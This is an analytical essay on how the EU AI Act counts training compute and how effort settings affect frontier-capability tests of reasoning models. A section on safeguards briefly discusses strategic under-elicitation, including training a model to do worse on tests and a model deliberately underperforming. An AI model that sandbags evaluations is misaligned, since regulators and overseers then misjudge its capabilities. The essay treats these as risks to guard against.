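| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
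| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Does not count | Usually does not count |
| Failed experiments and model evaluations | Does not count | Does not count |
| Answers to users | Does not count | Does not count |

#### Attempts during reinforcement learning

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule covers the attempts a model makes during training, because the model learns from them. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion using AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. During training, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

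For a language model, the difference is usually smaller. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it. If the model learns once from every attempt, generating the attempts adds only about a third to the computation used for the updates. Generation takes more computation than learning when the developer throws most of the attempts away.

#### Discarded outputs

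The Commission also counts the compute used to generate discarded outputs. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. But the annex excludes failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards, so a developer that keeps none of the 100 samples may not have to count any of that compute.

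Reinforcement learning produces borderline cases. Under DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero, if all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The computation used to generate them probably still counts, since it was part of a training run that succeeded as a whole.

Erben and colleagues' proposed rule is less clear on this point. They count all of AlphaGo Zero's search, including positions that never became training examples. But their detailed guidance lets providers exclude computation whose outputs never feed into a weight update, which could include rejected attempts.

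#### Data from another model

Suppose a company uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, and keeps the best trillion. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If the data stays private, the Commission would count all of it, including the compute for the discarded tokens.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because the company could reuse the data for other models, as it could a dataset written by people. They also want to treat companies that generate data themselves and companies that buy it alike. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion hard to reconcile with the Act. The Commission's rule fits the recital better but is harder to apply to purchased data, since the buyer may not know how large the model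 that generated it was or how much of that model's output the seller rejected.

The exception for public data creates an odd incentive for companies to publish their synthetic data. The Commission made the exception because a developer may be unable to distinguish synthetic text from other publicly accessible text. A company can identify the synthetic data it published itself, yet the wording seems to exempt that data too. Few companies would want to publish their reasoning data for this purpose, because competitors could also train on it.

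Distillation leaves a larger gap, because the Commission counts the computation a teacher model uses to generate private training data but not the computation that trained the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had warned that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that stays below. They suggested covering any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for such students. The Commission adopted neither idea in the annex.

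#### Answers to users

Computation used to answer users does not count toward the threshold, because the threshold concerns computation used for training and recital 111 covers only computation before deployment. The annex does not list answers to users among its examples, however. Testing a model at maximum effort does not add to the total either, because the Commission excludes evaluations. But if a company later trains on its users' conversations, the model's answers become private synthetic data. The annex has no exception for text that a model wrote for a customer, so the computation used to generate those answers could then count.

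### An example near the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses reinforcement learning. Generating the model's attempts takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company trains on one attempt in fifteen, which takes another 10^24 FLOP.

| Way of counting | Calculation (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 6 + 1 | 7 × 10^24 | Below |
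| Erben and colleagues, without discarded attempts | 6 + 1 + 0.3 | 7.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Erben and colleagues, with all attempts | 6 + 1 + 5 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| European Commission | 6 + 1 + 5 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |

Pre-training and the attempts alone add up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model exceeds the threshold under the Commission's rule even without the updates. The result depends on whether the discarded attempts count only because the company trains on so few of its attempts. If it trained on more than about 27 percent of all attempts, the updates would take the model over the threshold under every way of counting.

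The estimation method can also change the result. The Commission lets providers estimate compute from hardware use or from the model's architecture. The usual architectural formula includes only training tokens, so it leaves out text the model generated but did not train on. A company that used this formula would get 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that carefully recorded its hardware use would get 1.2 × 10^25.

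Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here that would be about 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold, because the architectural estimate omits the generated tokens. The company would have to add them before taking the mean to apply the method properly. Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together account for less than 20 percent of the total, but the attempts in this example account for 42 percent.

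The Commission accepts any estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A report of 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP would meet that standard if the true total were 1.2 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, so it cannot just choose the lowest permitted number, but an honest estimate could still put the model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

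The total can also grow after release, because later training by the same provider counts toward it. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their computation. A company that released this model after a short round of reinforcement learning could cross the threshold months later by continuing that training.

The choice of rule makes little difference for DeepSeek-R1, because even the high estimate of its total compute is less than half the threshold. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, whether a model crosses the threshold will more often depend on how the rule treats generated attempts.

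### Proposals to count computation per answer

Counting all the computation a model uses to answer users would make its classification depend on its popularity, so a modest model with many users would eventually cross the threshold without becoming more capable. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 5 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose looking at the computation per request instead. Their baseline is the amount a model would use if its developer had chosen its size to get the best result from the training budget. They convert any computation above the baseline into an equivalent amount of training compute, using the approximate exchange rates discussed in the previous section. If that much extra training compute would have taken the model over the threshold, they would treat it as having crossed.

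In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP, and its developer uses 10^15. They call this three orders of magnitude above the baseline, although it is four, and convert it into two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model then counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

The baseline is a more serious problem than the arithmetic slip. For a model of this size, 10^11 FLOP is roughly the computation for one token, not for a whole request. An ordinary 500-token answer uses about 500 times as much. Taken literally, the rule would put the model over the EU threshold without any extended reasoning. The rule would need a baseline that reflects the length of a normal answer, which is as hard to define for reasoning models here as under Ord's rule of thumb.

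Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that using much more computation per answer may be too expensive to be an attractive way around the threshold. They also argue that enforcement would be difficult for mathematics and coding. They think extra inference in these areas can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, so regulators would have to monitor how people use hundreds of much smaller models.

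#### Classifying the model or its use

Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds are meant to identify models that could be dangerous, whereas a threshold that included computation used in deployment would depend on how someone uses the model. The same weights could fall below the threshold in one product and above it in another. A provider of downloadable weights could not control whether its model crossed it, because any user could run thousands of attempts at a question.

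This objection is strong under the AI Act, which attaches the duties to the model and its provider. Using the highest effort setting the provider offers would partly answer it, because that setting is part of the product. But the provider could still change the setting without changing the weights, and users could add repeated attempts or several agents.

#### A lower threshold for reasoning models

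Ord suggests another rule, which would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference computation. This would include DeepSeek-R1 and the model in the example above, but not a conventional chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though that chatbot exceeds the present threshold.

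This largely avoids the objection about use, because a model's training is the same for every customer. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated, with fewer clear lines. Regulators would have to decide how much reasoning training is enough, and most models benefit from extra computation to some degree.

The condition would also exclude fewer models now than when Ord proposed it in early 2025. Reasoning training is now standard among leading developers and can be cheap to add, so the rule would work much like a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above that level at the end of 2024, but the number has probably grown considerably since.

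### Could designation cover these models instead?

Erben and colleagues leave deployment inference out of the threshold because they expect users and downstream companies to apply that compute. For smaller models that prove highly capable, they rely on designation under Article 51(1)(b). This is a good legal answer because a model like R1 can qualify on its capabilities without the Commission having to convert reasoning tokens into training FLOP.

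In practice, designation is slower and takes more work. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers have to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold, so the Commission itself has to find capable models below the threshold. The extra duties for those models begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, whereas they apply automatically to models above the threshold.

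Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that size could examine a few strong candidates but would struggle to test every new reasoning model at several effort settings.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, are more optimistic. They expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because the number of relevant providers should remain manageable. They also criticise the threshold for encouraging companies to game the FLOP count and for missing capable small models. Their project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in how the EU classifies models, but R1's results are consistent with the criticism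 about small models.

One proposal is to use the number of users as a simple measure that is harder to game. This would reflect a model's reach but could miss a powerful model that a few customers run at very high effort.

On balance, it makes more sense to keep deployment inference out of the FLOP count and test what the model can do with that inference. None of the proposed conversions is accurate enough to decide a model's legal status, and a capability test measures the result directly. But this works only if the Commission tests models below the threshold.

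### The case for raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold instead, to 10^26 FLOP. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and think that 10^25 catches too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to give a good estimate, but even a total in the low hundreds would be too many for 36 people to examine closely.

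The legal definition gives them some support. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as the most advanced models improve. If leading developers keep increasing training compute, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer close to the frontier.

But better algorithms and longer reasoning let models reach a given capability with less training, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues recognise this for algorithms, but still prefer a higher threshold because a lower one would bring in many older models. They would rely on designation to cover capable smaller models.

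Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would save less work than it appears to, because the Commission would have to gather the evidence, instead of providers, for every frontier-level model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The total workload would fall only if most models in that range were clearly behind the frontier.

Ord's proposal also uses 10^26 FLOP as its upper threshold. It differs from Erben and colleagues' recommendation mainly for reasoning models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which Ord's rule would cover automatically and theirs would cover only if they were designated.

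Erben and colleagues also suggest a check that could help the Commission find those models. The Commission would compare benchmark results with declared training compute and investigate models that score unusually well for their compute. They intended this to catch providers that under-report, but it could also identify candidates for designation. Longer reasoning would make a model's score look unusually high for its training compute even if its provider had declared everything correctly, so the Commission would need to know the effort setting used for each score.

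## What do EU documents say about the setting to test at?

None of the main EU documents specifies an effort setting for comparing a model with the frontier. A study for the Joint Research Centre gives the most detailed test procedure, covering the prompt, the temperature and the number of runs, but not how long the model may reason. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more thorough testing, but only of models already classified as having systemic risk. In its guidelines on contesting that classification, the Commission asks for benchmark results but does not mention effort.

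### The Joint Research Centre proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining a candidate model's benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with the same number for a reference model chosen by the regulator. Like the study by Erben and colleagues, it was written by outside experts and does not state the Commission's position. It also leaves open whether the method would be a suitable technical tool under Article 51.

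On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), gets no worked examples and runs at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and a setting of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The evaluator runs one benchmark once and each of the others three times, then averages the three scores. Averaging stops the evaluator from keeping only the best attempt, so a result like o1's 93 percent on AIME, which took 1,000 attempts per problem, would not count.

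For agent tasks, the model gets a command line, a Python tool and a code-editing tool. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not ask for the best possible software around the model, because they want to measure relative differences between models, not the most each can achieve. A ranking can be right even if every model scores below its best, but only if the procedure lowers all the scores about equally. Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models changed places as reasoning effort rose, so the ranking can depend on which effort setting testers choose if the procedure doesn't specify one.

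The procedure sets no effort level or token budget. The reference model in its example, GPT-4o, has no reasoning mode, so there was no effort level to choose for it. The researchers say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. With either one, the evaluator would have to decide how much the reference model may reason, as well as the model being tested. The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, and one of those updates could easily include an effort setting.

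They also propose a cost limit, which a test is more likely to exceed at higher effort. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if running it through a public API costs more than $1,000. They suggest using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If each cost as much as the average task in Artificial Analysis's index, 50 tasks would cost $71 with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, $312 with Astra at max and about $1,330 with Claude Fable 5.2 at max. When a benchmark is too expensive, they propose reducing the number of tasks rather than the amount of reasoning.

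### Working out the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to set the weights. This method puts the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and the researchers treat it as a measure of general capability. It gives the formula

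Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The study's first annex lists them as fractions, so 43.9 percent enters the formula as 0.439. The calculation for GPT-4o is as follows.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4o | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Ten-option questions on many subjects | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
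| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

The contributions add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The study reports 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights. A candidate has to score at least 0.99, and nine of the 33 models do, including GPT-4o itself. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90.

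To save work, the researchers would stop testing weak models early. They would drop any model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, then require at least 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5. These figures are only illustrative, but GPT-4o, the reference model, exceeds the last two by just 3.9 and 2.6 points. With minimums this close to the reference scores, testing a model at a slightly lower effort setting could end its assessment before anyone applies the formula.

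### The effect of turning reasoning on

Alibaba's *Qwen3* models allow a direct test of the formula because users can switch between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode trained into the same weights (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports results in both modes for the 4-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
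| GPQA-diamond | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, standing in for MATH-level-5 | 0.822 | 0.920 | 0.23 |

Turning reasoning on therefore adds about 0.56 to the model's total score through these two benchmarks alone, before rounding. With reasoning on, the model wrote about five times as many tokens on both. MATH500 contains problems of every difficulty, so its results are higher than they would be on level 5 alone. They are therefore unsuitable for calculating the total score, but they give a rough idea of the gain.

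In the study's table, five models are less than 0.56 below GPT-4o: Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Amazon's Nova Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus. A gain of 0.56 would put any of them above GPT-4o's score.

Suppose that, with reasoning off, a candidate model scores 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 42 percent on GPQA-diamond, 47 percent on MATH-level-5 and 85 percent on HumanEval (these figures are invented). It passes all the early minimums, but its total is 0.71, so it does not count as having high-impact capabilities. If reasoning raises its science and mathematics scores as much as it raised the Qwen model's, the total becomes 1.27 and the candidate does count as having them.

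The gain would probably be smaller for a leading model, because the best models have little room to improve on GPQA-diamond. They would have more room once the regulator replaced the old benchmarks with harder ones, as the proposal requires.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their ranking was by adding random errors to the benchmark results. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It was 0.97 when the errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and 0.91 when they had one of 5 points. But random errors raise some scores and lower others, whereas reasoning raised both of the Qwen model's results by about 10 points. Kendall's tau also describes the whole ranking, which can stay almost the same while one model crosses the frontier threshold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether changing the reasoning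 effort would change which models count as reaching the frontier.

### Why "chain of thought" is not enough

The instruction to use chain of thought does not clearly require a reasoning mode, because a model can write out its reasoning with that mode turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found implicit reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave in non-thinking mode, as judged by another model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens and got 24 percent right in non-thinking mode, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63 percent in thinking mode. A provider could reasonably describe either run as using chain of thought.

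Requiring reasoning to be on would still leave the token limit unspecified. *Sanzaru* (2026), which tests teams of agents that have to share information to defuse a changing bomb, ran Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 episodes at three settings. The success rate was 20.4 percent with thinking off, 30.6 percent with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7 percent without a cap, so removing the cap raised it almost three times as much as turning on capped thinking did.

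A very tight token limit can make a model look worse with reasoning than without it. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens in total for each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 87.5 percent with thinking off and 18 percent with thinking on, because 98.6 percent of its answers with thinking on hit the limit. The few that finished were all correct. The two modes scored the same only at 2,048 tokens.

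Removing the limit does not always solve the problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two small Qwen models sometimes reasoned until they filled their context window, and running them without a cap produced scores near zero. Alibaba had published no recommended cap for these models, so the report used 32,000 tokens, which it called "generous but arbitrary".

The Joint Research Centre study has an example of this kind of failure. DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched o1 in DeepSeek's own tests, ranks 31st of the 33 models with a score of −2.66, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3, scores 1.83. R1 got 7 percent on GPQA-diamond, whose questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and they describe their table as a proof of concept with many known failures.

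In a real assessment, R1's score of 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ruled it out at the first step. Because such a result can occur without cheating, a written procedure should also require evaluators to check how many answers hit the token limit.

### Safeguards against deliberate under-elicitation

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show what it can do. A provider that wants to avoid classification could deliberately do this badly, which Hobbhahn and colleagues call strategic under-elicitation, or train the model to do worse on the tests. To counter this, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. The regulator could also keep some test questions hidden.

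The document relies mainly on its test procedure to prevent under-elicitation. It says under-elicitation is unlikely on question-and-answer benchmarks because the instructions are so detailed, but acknowledges that agent tests are easier to manipulate. However, the instructions don't specify a reasoning effort setting, so a provider could follow them exactly and still submit a score obtained at low effort.

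They also expect companies to worry about their reputation, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This deters companies from submitting low scores only if the public sees the same score the regulator does. A company can advertise an accurate result at maximum effort and send the Commission an equally accurate result at low effort. Comparing each submission with the company's launch figures would expose the difference.

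If the regulator gets a substantially better result "with the same methods" that the provider says it used, the regulator's result takes precedence. This would catch a provider that lied about its method or carried it out badly, but not one that openly reported a low-effort test, because the regulator would repeat the test at low effort and get much the same score. To cover that case, the rule would also have to let the regulator raise the effort.

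Retesting also takes staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, but Stan put the evaluation unit's size at 36 people in July 2026.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access to models is not enough, because providers make testing decisions that they do not have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without telling providers what to choose. Reasoning effort would fit well in this classification. A provider that disclosed its effort setting could still submit a low-effort score, but the Commission would at least know which setting produced it.

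### The Code of Practice

Companies can choose to sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its testing rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk. The chapter defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities a model can likely attain. This is much more demanding than finding relative differences between models.

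Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Adapting test-time compute is one of the methods the chapter lists, along with better tools, prompts and fine-tuning. It does not specify an effort level, but it sets two minimums:

- Testing must match the elicitation that people misusing the model could achieve in the risk scenario under study.
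- It must match the way the provider expects people to use the model, including the software and tools around it.

The amount of reasoning a test needs therefore depends on the risk. Evaluators may need long runs and many attempts to test for a well-funded group looking for a flaw in critical software. A low effort setting may be more realistic for a campaign that sends millions of cheap persuasive messages. One model could need tests at several settings, so a company could not meet the standard just by always testing at the maximum.

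Evaluation teams must also have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Teams need engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the results. The company must then tell the AI Office how it elicited the model and how the scores compare across test settings. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would almost certainly reveal the problem if nearly every answer had run out of tokens, as in the 256-token test.

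The chapter also contains a comparison similar to the one with the frontier. A signatory can avoid some duties, such as outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities. The signatory again has a reason to want a low score, but here the elicitation rules apply and it must allow a safety margin for measurement errors. However, the chapter does not explicitly require the two models to run at the same reasoning effort.

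These duties bind signatories only for models already classified as having systemic risk, because the chapter defines "model" that way. A company preparing evidence that its model does not belong in that category is therefore not bound by the elicitation rules.

The duties may have an indirect effect, however, because they still apply during a challenge. A signatory whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must test it thoroughly while the Commission considers its arguments, and must normally report the results by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission could compare those results with the scores in the company's challenge, unless it accepted the arguments before the company had done the testing.

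### Evidence for contesting the presumption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a provider can submit when its model exceeds the compute threshold but, in its view, lacks high-impact capabilities. It should include what it knows at the time about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results or forecasts of them. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

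- the architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- the data processing and training techniques
- the types of input and output
- the expected tool use and context length

This part of the guidelines does not prescribe an effort setting, a token budget or a number of attempts. Context length comes closest, but it only sets an upper limit on reasoning. For example, GPT-6 Astra has the same context window at low and max effort, but its index scores at those settings differ by 14 points. The guidelines also request any other information that may bear on the model's capabilities, which is broad enough to cover the effort setting, though a provider could easily overlook that setting.

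The omission matters more when a provider has to forecast its scores. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, when it has no final scores to submit. It could predict them from earlier models using scaling laws, but a forecast based only on training compute would leave out the gain from reasoning. To forecast a reasoning model's score, the provider also has to assume an amount of test-time compute, and the Commission cannot assess the forecast without knowing that amount.

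The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so a low score would probably carry less weight for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP than for one just above 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The provider could respond with results at other settings.

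A provider that hides the setting also takes a risk. If the Commission accepts its arguments and they later turn out to have rested on substantially incomplete or misleading information, the provider has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. A low-effort score presented as the model's general level of ability could well count as such information. The guidelines do not cover this case, so a provider could argue that it had supplied everything the Commission asked for.

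### Two readings of "recorded"

"Recorded" in the Act's definition could mean the best published result for the reference model, or the result that model gets when tested under the same procedure as the candidate.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions when o1 is the reference. On AIME, o1 scored 74 percent with one attempt per problem and 93 percent at best. A candidate that scores 80 percent with one attempt is 13 points below o1's best published result but 6 points above its score under the same procedure.

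The best published result is certainly a recorded one, so ordinary language gives some support to using it. Using it also means the regulator doesn't have to retest the reference model, and would have avoided the mistake with R1 if R1 had been the reference. But the two models' results aren't comparable unless the candidate gets an equally generous test. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results came from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. Their procedure gives a candidate no examples and one attempt, so comparing its score with those records would make the candidate look weaker than it is.

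The best-published reading also creates awkward incentives. Each time a leading developer set a record by using more computation, the threshold would rise for every other model, even if no model's weights had improved. A company that tested its own model at low effort would then find it easier to stay out of the category.

Testing both models with the same procedure fits the purpose of the comparison better, because "match or exceed" means little if the two scores come from different tests. It is also compatible with the wording, since a result the regulator obtains for the reference model becomes a recorded result. The Joint Research Centre proposal works this way, and the regulator keeps a table of models and their benchmark scores. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will consider whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, but it does not choose between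 the two readings.

Testing two models with the same procedure can still be unfair if the procedure works for one but not the other. If R1 had been the reference model in the Joint Research Centre study, the threshold would have been −2.66, and 30 of the other 32 models would have exceeded it. When a reference model scores far below its published results, the evaluator should check for cut-off answers or software faults before using the new score.

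The regulator would also have to retest the reference model whenever it changed the benchmarks or instructions, which could be every six months under the proposal. Retesting requires access to the model, but companies often withdraw old models. Even with access, the regulator would have to decide what counts as the same procedure for two reasoning models. It could give both the same effort label, the same number of tokens or the same budget, and these choices can produce different results.

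## How can the effort of two models be put on a common scale?

Companies define effort labels such as "high" differently, so two models at the same setting can use very different amounts of computation. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 at max wrote about five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra at max. It cost 4.3 times as much per task but took only 2.3 times as long, so the size of the difference depends on whether effort is measured in tokens, cost or time.

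An evaluator can pair effort labels by hand. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high. Pairing labels is a judgement, and a pair that works for mathematics may not work for coding, because a label changes the length of the reasoning more on some tasks than on others. The researchers also gave all the models the same token limits, which do not depend on what each company means by "high".

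### Tokens

A token count measures how much text a model reads or writes, and software can easily enforce a limit on it. But models split text into tokens differently, so the same page of reasoning might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* corrects for this when it compares speeds by converting each model's tokens into those of a standard OpenAI tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

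That conversion requires the text of the reasoning, but many companies show customers only a summary or nothing at all. An outsider must then rely on the number the company reports. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses the companies' counts for its index wherever they are available. These counts are reasonably credible because companies usually charge for reasoning tokens, so under-reporting them would cost the company money and over-reporting them would overcharge its customers. However, only someone with access to the company's logs can check them.

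Evaluators also disagree about which tokens to count. McFadyen and colleagues count input and output together, while Artificial Analysis's tokens-per-task figure covers output only. If an agent takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, it writes 100,000 tokens in all. But if the software sends back the whole history at every step, the model also reads almost 5 million tokens, so the combined count is about 50 times the output count. Much of that reading takes little new computation, because providers can store the results of processing earlier text.

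Small technical differences can also change how many tokens a model uses. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then. The interface METR used had no option for requesting several alternative outputs at once, so the agent software used more tokens for each action. METR warns that this can make comparisons of absolute token use between models misleading.

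### FLOP

FLOP measure computation directly, regardless of the tokenizer. In the following example, a small model writes a long answer and a large model writes a short one. The example uses invented figures and assumes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens written | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| FLOP | 2 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
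| Cost at $2 and $20 per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Cost at $5 and $15 per million tokens | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Time at 200 and 80 tokens per second | 250 seconds | 125 seconds |

The small model uses five times as many tokens as the large one but half the FLOP. It is cheaper only if its price per token is less than a fifth of the large model's.

The FLOP figures leave out attention, which matters more for the longer answer. If the small model has 40 layers and a token dimension of 5,000, attention raises its total by about half. If the large model has 100 layers and a dimension of 12,000, attention raises its total by about 6 percent. With attention included, the small model uses about 70 percent as many FLOP as the large one, rather than half as many.

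An outsider can make this calculation for a model with published weights, but leading companies rarely disclose how many active parameters their closed models have. The Commission can more easily make it, because it asks providers that contest classification for the number of parameters. The result could still miss some computation. For example, some providers speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens for it to check, and the rejected drafts don't appear in the output.

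### Price

Price measures reading, writing and tool use in one unit, and anyone can look up a provider's list prices. METR (2026) points out that comparing models with human work requires a common unit such as dollars, and that the total should ideally include costs such as running experiments. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, uses retail prices rather than the provider's own costs.

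But a price also reflects profit margins, competition and discounts. If a company halves its prices, its model's measured effort halves even though the model has not changed. A fixed dollar budget also buys more computation as prices fall, so tests run a year apart on the same budget may not be equally demanding. Discounts for stored input differ between providers, which matters most for agents that repeatedly read the same history.

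Until a company publishes its prices, outsiders can only estimate what a run costs. ARC Prize first estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per problem in the most expensive configuration it tested. ARC Prize later raised that estimate to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. A ranking by cost would have changed even though the runs were the same.

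Cost per task also rises when the tasks get bigger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates spending on larger tasks from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR in which models rebuild whole programs, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the low end of that range, two 40-hour weeks, would cost $8,000, so the model cost at most about 3 percent as much. By that measure the effort was modest, although $251 is many times the cost of a task in most benchmarks.

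### Elapsed time

Anyone with access to a model can time its answers, and the delay matters to users. But the time depends heavily on the provider's chips and how busy its servers are. If time were the measure of effort, the same model would appear to use half as much effort for the same answer on hardware twice as fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report how long agents take, because the time varies greatly with the provider and the agent software.

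Elapsed time also doesn't account for parallel work, since ten attempts run side by side take about as long as one. A time limit still helps keep a test manageable. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and Epoch AI now limits attempts on its leaderboard to seven days.

### Number of attempts

The number of attempts is easy to state, and users can increase it by asking again. But it is a poor measure of computation unless the attempts are about the same length. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total token budget the same. They counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, which assumes a perfect checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average score rose from 41.7 to 60.6 percent with ten runs. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, because each attempt at those problems needs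 a large token budget.

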